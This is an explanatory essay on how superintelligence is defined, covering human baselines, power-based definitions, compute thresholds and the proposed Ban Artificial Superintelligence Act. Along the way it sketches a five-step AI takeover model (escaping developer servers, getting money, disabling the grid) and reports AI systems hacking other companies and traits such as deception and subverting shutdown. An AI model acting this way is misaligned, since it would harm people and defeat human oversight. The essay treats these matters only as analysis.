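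Newer models are still uneven. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found them strongest in language, social cognition and memory for facts. Their weakest areas included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* likewise describes systems that outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but remain "spikey". The company's 2026 definition doesn't specify any domains, so winning a few such competitions could be enough to meet it.

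Requiring a minimum score on every item is most useful when the list is short. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, learning and reasoning. They expect a system with a significant weakness in any of them to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. On a list of 14,000 skills, the lowest score would probably be for something obscure, so it would be better to require success at a minimum share of them. But a share doesn't distinguish failures at obscure skills from failure at one skill that nearly all the others depend on. A sensible reading of "virtually all" would therefore require both a minimum score on each basic faculty and success at a high share of the detailed tasks.

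This difficulty might be temporary. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it lacked, although they expect the most capable systems to remain uneven in their abilities. In the meantime, a system can fail the definition and still be dangerous, because, as *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out, superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. One could object that planning a biological attack, for example, takes several skills together, and that a very uneven system would depend on people to fill its gaps. Morris and colleagues make both points, but they also warn that very high ability in a few areas could transform society before any system is generally intelligent. A strict definition of "superintelligence" is therefore a poor guide to dangers that require only some of its abilities.

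### Which humans

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. This is true of the phrase on its own, but writers can fix the problem by specifying which people they mean, from an ordinary adult to the whole of humanity.

Burnell and colleagues propose measuring how ordinary adults perform by testing a demographically representative sample of people with at least an upper secondary education. The 2023 levels compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of written English leaves out people who don't know English. The two comparisons differ most for rare skills. If one adult in a thousand can read an ancient script, a machine that reads it worse than all of them still beats 99.9% of adults, but none of those who have the skill.

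A system at a high percentile can also be well below the best humans. Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties can match almost anyone in their sample. But among a billion people like those sampled, ten million would do better in any given faculty. A stronger test would require the system to match the best score in the sample, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Even beating the best score in a random sample of 1,000 would be weak evidence that a system could beat the best people alive, because such a sample has only about a 0.1% chance of including anyone from the top one in a million.

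The phrase "every human" is meant to solve this, and for some tasks champions are easy to find. Even then, people disagree about the result, as with Deep Blue, which Bostrom's table lists as superhuman but Morris and colleagues place one level lower, as exceptional. For tasks without championships, such as running a school or settling a family quarrel, nobody knows who the best person is.

The phrase also leaves unclear whether a machine must beat people's average scores or the best person at each task. Suppose three specialists each score 95 in their own subject and 30 in the other two, so that each averages about 52. A machine that scores 80 in all three subjects has a much higher average than any of the specialists, but loses to one of them in every subject. *Human ≠ AGI* argued that if the abilities of the AI systems of 2020 were combined in one agent, that agent would on average outperform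 any person across all possible problems, though perhaps not humanity as a whole. Few people in 2020 thought that combining existing systems was all superintelligence required, which is a good reason to compare the machine with the best person at each task. However, those people together have a wider range of abilities than any one human. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, and define AGI by what a single well-educated person can do, explicitly excluding the combined knowledge of all such people.

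### Groups, and how long they get

People do most difficult work in groups, and a group's results depend on its size and its deadline. In 2023 Ngo suggested stating both. A system reaches the level (t, n) if it outperforms any group of n human experts working together on a task for time t. The older definitions did not specify a time. Adding people can't always make up for having less time. A hundred people can proofread an encyclopedia in a hundredth of the time one person needs, but they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the one before it. A system might therefore beat a thousand experts who have an hour and lose to one expert who has a year, so both numbers are needed to describe how capable it is.

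In these terms, Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at an n in the tens of thousands and a t of ten years, with the system finishing in perhaps a year or less. Over ten years, 30,000 experts would put 300,000 years of work into a single problem. This idealised group is drawn from the entire human population and coordinates well, and the standard is the best it could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group". In effect, the system is compared with all of humanity.

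Having to beat a crowd of people is a much higher standard for work that many people can share. In chess, the best "group" may be one grandmaster, so the standard is hardly higher than beating the world champion. Genewein and colleagues also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so they don't have to decide where an individual AI ends and an organisation begins.

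Nobody can run this contest, because it requires 30,000 perfectly coordinated experts with the technology of 2010. Real research fields are about the right size, but they split their effort over many problems and duplicate a good deal of work. Comparing a system's output with what a field achieved between 2010 and 2020 would therefore set the bar too low, by an unknown amount. The contest works better as a description of the scale Genewein and colleagues have in mind than as a test.

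### The moving target

The date is set at 2010 because better tools keep raising human performance, and AI now raises it faster. Morris and colleagues left open whether people in a test should have tools, including AI, and suggested that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would rather compare it with a driver with modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The 2026 sequel starts with people who have no tools. Burnell and colleagues give people and machines the same access to external tools, but also test an AI system with any tools built into it. They admit that including built-in tools is a little like calling a person more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator.

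OpenAI's 2026 wording compares the system with humans who use AI, but doesn't specify which AI they use. Suppose this year's model scores 95 on some task, while experts score 60 by themselves, 85 with last year's model and 100 with this year's. The model beats unaided experts by 35 points and experts using last year's model by 10, but it scores 5 points below experts who use it. Whether it meets the definition therefore depends on what the experts may use.

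If people may use the system being tested, it should never beat them, because they can always submit its answer unchanged. It can win only when they make its answers worse, as people often do when they overrule a better forecaster. The contest would then measure how well people judge when to leave an answer alone. If people may use only an older AI, the definition makes more sense, but the standard rises with every new release. A company could build steadily better systems for decades without any of them counting as superintelligent, as long as each was only a little better than people using the previous one.

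Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 to stop their experts from building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. They state that ten years would not be long enough for the group to build one. That assumption is reasonable, but the definition partly depends on it. If the experts may invent new tools as they go, some of them could spend the decade on AI, and the real field got from 2010 to the language model GPT-3 in that time. A stricter version would also forbid the group to use anything invented after 2010, but that would make the contest even less realistic.

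If the definition uses humans at a fixed date as its baseline, "superintelligence" gradually stops meaning superiority to living people. In 2050, a system might still far outperform the experts of 2010 but be no match for the experts of 2050. This is acceptable for a law or a forecast, because both need a threshold that doesn't move. But an argument about whether people could resist a hostile AI needs to compare it with the people who would actually face it, with whatever tools they have by then.

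### Human obsolescence

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that does not pit people against machines. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, a system is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This avoids the difficulty with OpenAI's wording, because it assumes that people will use the system and depends only on whether they add anything. It also resembles Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency, under which people can find nothing to correct, but it is based on an overall score rather than on each error.

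They give two reasons for not adopting this definition. It is stricter than their main one, perhaps much stricter, because people who work with AI may keep contributing long after the AI has overtaken every unaided group. It could also be misread as meaning that people would be obsolete. Even if they could add no thinking to a powerful system's work, people would still be needed to direct that work towards results they find useful.

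The name causes part of the misunderstanding, and a less exciting one would help. But the definition would also need to separate information about what people want from help with the thinking, which is not always possible. For example, a family knows things about how it wants to live that the architect designing its house doesn't. A system that is allowed to ask the family questions gets human help, and one that isn't will do worse, however intelligent it is.

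The bar can also be lower. In the earlier example of forecasting coin tosses, machine A would pass this test with only a slight lead over the expert. Machine B, which was far more accurate, would fail because the expert had seen one toss that it had not.

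## Defined by what the system could bring about

Read literally, Good's definition excludes a machine that far surpasses every human at everything except fine cooking, even though that machine could still cure cancer, conquer the Earth or turn people into paperclips. *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, the forum post that gives this example, concludes that surpassing people at everything is sufficient but not necessary for the kind of AI worth worrying about. The post's own criterion is whether a machine can outwit people when its goals conflict with theirs. Such a machine matters enormously even if it can't make cheesecake or understand comedy.

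A definition of this kind selects domains by their consequences, so it avoids the question of whether 95% of skills counts as "virtually all". Being bad at cooking would hardly limit a machine's ability to gain power, whereas being bad at strategy would limit it greatly. Applying the definition still requires a judgement about which abilities have large consequences.

### Abilities that confer power

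The post rejects several other criteria for the same reason. A machine that improved itself but got stuck below human level would be no great concern, whereas one that engineers built far above human level would be, even if it could never improve itself. A formal score doesn't help much either. If the smartest human scored 3.1 on Legg and Hutter's measure and an AI scored more, we would know only that the AI was smarter by that measure. (Their scores can't actually exceed 1, but the argument doesn't depend on the number.)

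A thing can act against someone's will without being dangerous in the post's sense. An airport monorail can take a passenger to the wrong terminal against their will, and a virus harms its host by reproducing, but neither outwits anybody, because neither pursues complex goals in a complex environment. The definition therefore still relies on a notion of intelligence, at least to exclude such cases.

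The post's criterion is that the machine is "able and motivated" to outwit humans. Including motive is a problem because a machine could then stop being a superintelligence when its goals changed, even if it kept all its abilities. According to the post itself, a harmful AI and a helpful one may differ only in their goals. One commenter objected that most AI programs had no goals in the outside world. A program that designs aircraft wings, for example, searches for the wings that perform best in its simulated air. That was a fair description of much AI at the time, but in 2026 several companies acknowledged that their systems had broken into other companies' computers, according to the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Ability is the better criterion because people can change a system's goals, by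 accident or on purpose, after someone has classified it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines "advanced capability" by ability alone in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, at that level of skill, give significant power in today's world. Examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Carlsmith treats two further properties separately: making and carrying out plans, and understanding the world well enough to see what power over it would achieve. His argument about risk needs all three properties, but none of them requires a system to be good at everything. Bostrom's 2014 book gives a similar list of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money.

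Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more interested in benefits. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Unlike Good and Bostrom, Amodei specifies the number of copies and their speed, which greatly increase what the system could do. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human thinking in a year.

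Amodei expected this to speed up biology only about tenfold, with 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because experiments take time and data are scarce. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, makes the same point with a model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

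Suppose a project needs 80 weeks of thinking followed by 20 weeks of growing cells. An AI that thinks ten times faster than the researchers finishes in 8 + 20 = 28 weeks, and one that thinks a thousand times faster finishes in 20.08 weeks. The second AI thinks a hundred times faster than the first but shortens the project by only another 28%. Growing the cells in two weeks would shorten it far more, without any change to the AI. Results in the world are therefore a poor measure of how intelligent a system is, even when they are what people care about.

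### The same system in a different world

The ability to take control depends just as heavily on a system's surroundings. Suppose a takeover requires five steps, such as escaping from the developer's computers, getting money and disabling the electricity grid, and the system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That chance can change even if the system's abilities stay the same. If better security cuts the chance at each step to 20%, the overall chance falls to about 0.03%. If people instead let AI systems run more of their factories, banks and weapons, and the chance at each step rises to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 59%.

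| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 59% |

A machine could therefore be a superintelligence one year and an ordinary program the next, after a round of software updates. It could also qualify with a million copies running but not with a thousand.

Under this kind of definition, whether a system qualifies depends partly on the world's defences. That is reasonable for judging how much danger people are in, because the danger also changes with the defences, but it is much more awkward for classifying systems. Carlsmith's phrase "in today's world" fixes the threshold by dating the comparison, but like the 2010 baseline of Genewein and colleagues, it becomes less relevant as the world changes.

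The word "can" also needs a probability. Almost any capable agent has a tiny chance of taking over the world, and the definitions do not set a threshold above which that chance counts as an ability. Nobody can measure a real system's chance by experiment, since the only conclusive test would be a takeover. Evaluators can test hacking or persuasion separately, but to combine the results they have to assume how success at one step relates to success at the others. A system clever enough to get past one defence may also get past the rest. If the five steps in the example always succeed or fail together, the chance of a takeover is 50% rather than 3%.

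### A petition and a bill

Political texts have defined superintelligence both by how well it performs compared with humans and by its power over them. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

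The statement defines superintelligence by performance against humans, but the definition appears in the introduction, not in the demand itself. The introduction also gives the reasons for the ban, which are possible consequences of superintelligence: people could lose their jobs, their freedom and control of their future, or become extinct. The text does not explain why a system must surpass people at essentially everything before it can cause these harms. This vagueness is useful in a petition, because people who disagree about what superintelligence is, or why it is dangerous, can sign the same two lines. A court, however, would need to know who measures the scientific consensus and how much public support is "strong".

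By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bans on superintelligence, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either a test based on human performance or one based on the ability to disempower humanity.

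The sponsors changed the wording between the two dates. Readers can compare their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with news reports on the introduced bill by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

| | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Introduced bill, as the reporters describe it |
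|---|---|---|
| Performance against humans | "match or exceed" | exceed |
| Range | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | most domains or tasks |
| Power to do harm | disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | destroy or disempower humanity |

The word "match" makes a large difference, because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is roughly what most writers call AGI. Sanders announced the bill on the same day OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the summary's ban on superintelligence would have applied to Astra.

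The later wording is narrower. A system might be ahead of people in 30 domains out of 100, level with them in 30 and behind in 40. It would match or exceed them in 60 domains, which could easily be "a broad range", but exceed them in only 30, which is not "most". It would therefore fall under the summary but not meet the performance test in the introduced bill. Even so, the test covers systems that are only slightly better than people, which neither Good nor Bostrom would have called superintelligent.

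The power test is closer to the forum post's idea of outwitting humanity. In Cappelletti's account, it covers a system capable enough to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The word "plan" excludes a simple alarm system with control of nuclear missiles, which could destroy much of humanity without planning anything. But the test still has the problems of surroundings and probability. A developer could run every available test on a model and still not know whether it was legal, because the answer would also depend on the state of the world's defences. The summary's mention of "undermining" a government sets an even lower threshold, since a network of fake accounts might do that without coming close to disempowering humanity.

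In any case, the bill's critics have concentrated on a different provision, which bans systems well before they pass either test.

### Traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them, Del Schlangen writes in Reason (November 2026). The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: providing "uplift" in the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

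These traits closely resemble Bostrom's superpowers. Speeding up AI research corresponds to a system improving its own intelligence, hacking appears on both lists, and deception is part of social manipulation. But Bostrom was describing abilities far beyond human level, while the bill requires only that a system display a trait.

The sponsors' early summary mentions "dangerous capabilities" only as something a new federal agency would monitor and remove, and gives subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as examples. The press release from the same day was closer to the final bill because it proposed banning systems with such abilities. According to Stan, even the later section-by-section summary lists self-modification as a warning sign. A developer who relied on the summaries might expect to have to remove the ability, but the bill would make having it a crime.

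Schlangen's main objection is that the Act would outlaw AI that already exists. He cites its sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both descriptions match traits on the list. A day before Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI) in November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the bill uses "automate" without an adverb, so any automation might be enough.

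Some of the traits could also apply to systems that nobody would call superintelligent. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs, and a narrow program for designing proteins might help someone make a biological weapon. A court might well read the list more sensibly, but it would be choosing which systems the list covers. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Schlangen notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer could therefore go to prison for ignoring a known risk that a new model would have a forbidden trait, even if nobody had wanted it to.

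Casar answered the charge that the bill goes too far by saying that it would not pause all AI, and he spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. That is true of the pause, which applies only to the largest systems, but Schlangen's objection concerns the ban on traits. The sponsors give a better reply when they explain why they wrote the bill. They say that companies are already losing control of their models, which they call unacceptable. Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes." The sponsors see the bill's coverage of existing systems as a reason to pass it. Some employees of the leading AI companies support them. One of these employees, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

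Schlangen is probably right about what the bill covers, since both sides describe today's models in much the same way. The two sides disagree about whether the law should forbid a system for what it might lead to. Supporters can reasonably reply that a ban that applied only once a system could overpower humanity would come too late to be enforced. That justifies banning systems earlier, but it also makes "superintelligence" a misleading name for what the bill bans.

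Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would cover only recursive self-improvement. Such a bill could avoid covering the poker program, but it would have to define "recursive self-improvement", which according to Schlangen appears once in the Act, without a definition. AI already helps people write the software that trains its successors, so the definition would have to specify how much help counts as recursive self-improvement.

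The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants an AI agency and might accept a long pause, also opposes the ban. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) calls a permanent ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and the proposal naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI. Marcus also feared that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He was responding to the wording of 3 September, but the later change from "a broad range" to "most" domains makes the benchmarks more important, because examiners would have to count the domains. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously, but he too wanted a "more measured approach".

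Marcus prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Developers could keep building narrow tools, and systems significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber abilities and autonomy. To build anything with greater "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy", they would have to show an independent authority that they could control it. This rule compares each new system with existing AI rather than with humans. It also gives developers a way to earn permission, whereas the Act would require Congress to repeal a ban. But if the frontier means the best system anywhere, a foreign company could raise it by releasing a better one, so a system that needed permission in January might not need it in June. The authority would also have to combine three abilities into one judgment, even when a new system is more autonomous than the old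 one but worse at programming.

### Counting operations instead

Legislators can avoid these questions by regulating something easier to measure. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. The Act uses it for its temporary pause. Stan reports that, under the bill's section-by-section summary, an "advanced" AI system is one trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and work on such systems would stop until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules.

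The number is large but not hard to check. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second reach it in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Developers can also estimate the total before they begin, using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token, or piece of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about

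6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens, it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and falls under the pause. Nobody has to train the model first and then find out whether it can disempower humanity.

This clarity makes compute attractive for laws with many purposes. The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure of 10²⁵ to presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, but lets the developer argue otherwise. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses 10²⁶. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as a light-touch, transparency-based law for developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley would require federal tests of "advanced" systems, which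 it identifies by how developers trained them. Companies that do not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

However, compute is an imperfect proxy for ability. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, he warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

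Better methods make the problem worse over time. If developers halve the compute they need for a given level of ability every year, then after three years they can build the equivalent of a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using only 1.25 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Some improvements are much faster. About four months after OpenAI announced its first "reasoning" model, university researchers could add similar reasoning to an existing model for less than $5,000. A cap on compute would do little if superintelligence required only a clever new method, but it would work well if superintelligence required ever larger training runs, because huge collections of chips are hard to hide.

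Some proposals regulate data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* defines the data centres it covers by their computing capacity. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez call for a moratorium on AI data centres, partly because of surveillance, sexual deepfakes and rising electricity bills. An inspector can easily see a data centre but can learn little from it about what a system can do, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve millions of harmless requests.

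Other drafts combine a technical category with a description of harm. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, defines "frontier models" and "frontier developers" as well as "catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Lori Trahan's office. Under this approach, a system's legality does not depend on whether it is a superintelligence.

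How accurate a stand-in must be depends on what the law uses it for. If crossing the threshold only triggers a report or a safety test, a harmless model above it causes some paperwork, and a dangerous model below it is treated as it would be without the law. Both mistakes are far more serious if the threshold triggers a permanent ban with prison sentences. Compute is therefore better for deciding which systems officials should examine than for deciding which are superintelligent.

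### The president's "superintelligence"

President Donald Trump used the word much more broadly than these bills define it. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He added, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," and claimed that the United States was well ahead of China.

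Roll Call noted that "superintelligence" generally refers to theoretical AI beyond AGI. Trump uses it to cover the systems people already have. That week, Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits to AI, including a ban on superintelligence, the same word Trump used for what he wanted to win. A statute would settle the meaning in its definitions section, but in a speech or an informal promise between leaders, a "ban on superintelligence" could mean anything from a ban on a hypothetical mind to a ban on chatbots.

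Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that such names distort public fears and the law. "Intelligence" is what the computer scientist Marvin Minsky called a "suitcase word", one that covers reasoning, perception, learning and other distinct processes. Sinha compares AI with privacy, which the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats as a cluster of overlapping protections with no single essential feature.

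The Act's six precursor traits can be read as an attempt at such a cluster, although the Act bans a system that has any one of them, and in a cluster no single feature is decisive. If the Act required several traits together, it would no longer cover the poker program, and it would come closer to Carlsmith's set of tasks that confer power. Developers would then have a reason to build systems with one trait fewer than the ban required.

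## The view that there is no single quantity to surpass

If "intelligence" covers many separate abilities, a machine may be better than humans at some and worse at others, and there may be no way to say which is more intelligent overall. The technology writer Kevin Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept", in a list that The New Atlantis reproduces.

That goes too far, as a comparison of suitcases shows. A suitcase of 70 × 30 × 20 cm has a larger sum of sides than one of 50 × 40 × 25 cm (120 cm against 115 cm), but it holds less (42 litres against 50). Which one is "bigger" depends on the measure. But a suitcase of 75 × 45 × 30 cm is bigger than both on either measure, because it is longer, wider and deeper. In the same way, a machine that beat every person in every domain would be smarter than people however anyone weighted the domains. Good and Bostrom compare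 minds domain by domain, so their definitions don't need a single scale. Other objections are harder to answer. Some concern the concept of superintelligence, and others only the claim that it will come soon or grow fast.

### Humans as specialists

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, co-written by the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, rejects the idea that people have general intelligence. Some who hold this idea mean that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning and abstract thinking. Others mean that people can train for any task, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. LeCun and his co-authors think both groups use circular reasoning, because they define generality in human terms and then find that humans have it.

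They believe evolution made people good at what survival required. Walking is easy for us and hard for computers, and the reverse is true of chess. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied in December 2025 that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in all computable environments. They think the brain is general in the weaker sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they cannot see their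 blind spots.

The two sides are talking about different things. Hassabis is right that a patient person with enough paper could, in principle, work through a chess program's calculations by hand. But a single move would take far longer than a lifetime, so LeCun is right that this would be useless in a match.

LeCun and his co-authors propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", or SAI. Such a system could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. It would not need these skills in advance. LeCun and his co-authors would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because testers could never finish checking an endless list of them.

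Speed of learning is a sensible thing to measure, but it does not remove the need for choices. Suppose two systems practise the same task:

| Attempts | System A's score | System B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 95 |

System A learns faster if the pass mark is 60, but only system B reaches 90. Somebody has to set the mark, choose the tasks and combine the results. SAI supplies a quantity, but it also leaves the range of domains as open as the older definitions do. The abstract covers anything "important" that people can do, the formal definition covers any task they can do, and the "utility" of tasks beyond human ability remains undefined.

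These are objections to the word "general" in AGI, not to superintelligence. Neither Good nor Bostrom assumed that humans were general, and if people are narrow specialists, surpassing them should be easier. The argument from the no-free-lunch theorems, that a generalist will lose to specialists, does not rule out superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to outperform people, not the best specialised machines. It could predict protein structures less accurately than AlphaFold and still do it better than any human.

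### Skill and the ability to acquire it

LeCun and his co-authors say their definition is closest to one that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* quotes Chollet's definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks.

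On this view, high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Suppose a program and a person reach the same standard at a new game, the program after five million games and the person after 500. The person needed only a ten-thousandth of the practice. If the program's developer had written a winning strategy into it, its skill would reflect only the developer's knowledge. Legg and Hutter took the opposite position when they accepted an enormous table of ready-made answers as intelligent, although by Chollet's definition the table has acquired no skill.

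A machine that needed vastly more practice than people do could therefore outperform everyone at every existing task and still not be a superintelligence in this sense. This is a serious objection to definitions based on performance, but not to the idea of superintelligence, which could mean learning far more efficiently than people.

Chollet's opponents can reply that what a machine can do matters more than how much practice it took. One copy may need five million games to learn, but afterwards every copy can play. This reply is good for familiar tasks but weaker for new ones, because a war or an unknown disease offers few chances to practise, and a system that needs a lot of practice may not be ready in time.

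The efficiency measure also depends on what counts as experience. People are born with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If those years count, the person in the example needed much more experience than 500 games. Chollet's definition allows for prior knowledge, but someone still has to quantify it.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would count both skill and the ability to acquire it as part of intelligence. They compare the two with what psychologists call crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning). They see no straightforward, non-arbitrary way to weigh one against the other.

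### Whether minds come in amounts

Brock (2026) raises a more basic objection to all these measures in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*. Without defining intelligence, Brock argues that nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts, whatever it turns out to be.

Brock relies on a 1997 paper by the psychologist Joel Michell. According to Michell, instances of a true quantity can be added as well as ordered. Length is a quantity in this sense, since two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, but nationality is not. Finding out whether an attribute has this structure is a scientific task, separate from building a test that produces numbers. Michell accused psychologists of building tests without first doing that scientific work.

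An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a reference group, so, as with degrees Celsius, a score of 140 does not mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. Brock compares IQ with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which ones can scratch the others. Topaz, corundum and diamond are one step apart on that scale, but the steps are not equal amounts of hardness. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

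Brock thinks AI companies make this mistake. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Three models that used 10, 100 and 1,000 units of resources would then score 1, 2 and 3, so intelligence would rise in equal steps. If intelligence were proportional to resources, the second step would be ten times as large as the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and Altman's formula gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

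Money is a real quantity, but earnings depend on demand as well as ability. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation lowers her rates. According to documents that Brock cites, OpenAI and Microsoft nevertheless once used money as the measure, agreeing to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits.

The assumption is common. In *AI as IA*, a chapter on using AI to enhance people, Erler and Müller (2025) note that writers typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and adding "more of the same". They do not dispute this.

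Despite his title, Brock makes a better case that the assumption is unproven than that it is false. Temperature does not add up like length either, since mixing two buckets of water at 20 degrees does not give water at 40, yet people could tell hot from cold long before physicists justified a scale. Intelligence might turn out to be similar, and Brock treats the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests as the serious reply. For now, his argument counts against saying "twice as intelligent" or drawing a straight line through a graph of intelligence. A definition that only requires a machine to do better than people in each domain avoids the objection, although "far" better still requires a scale within the domain.

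In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more computing hardware may not always produce a smarter AI. But they argue that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet humans are plainly far ahead of chimpanzees. This is a good answer to Kelly because it shows that a gap can be obvious without a unit to measure it, though it doesn't show that machines will get similarly far ahead of us.

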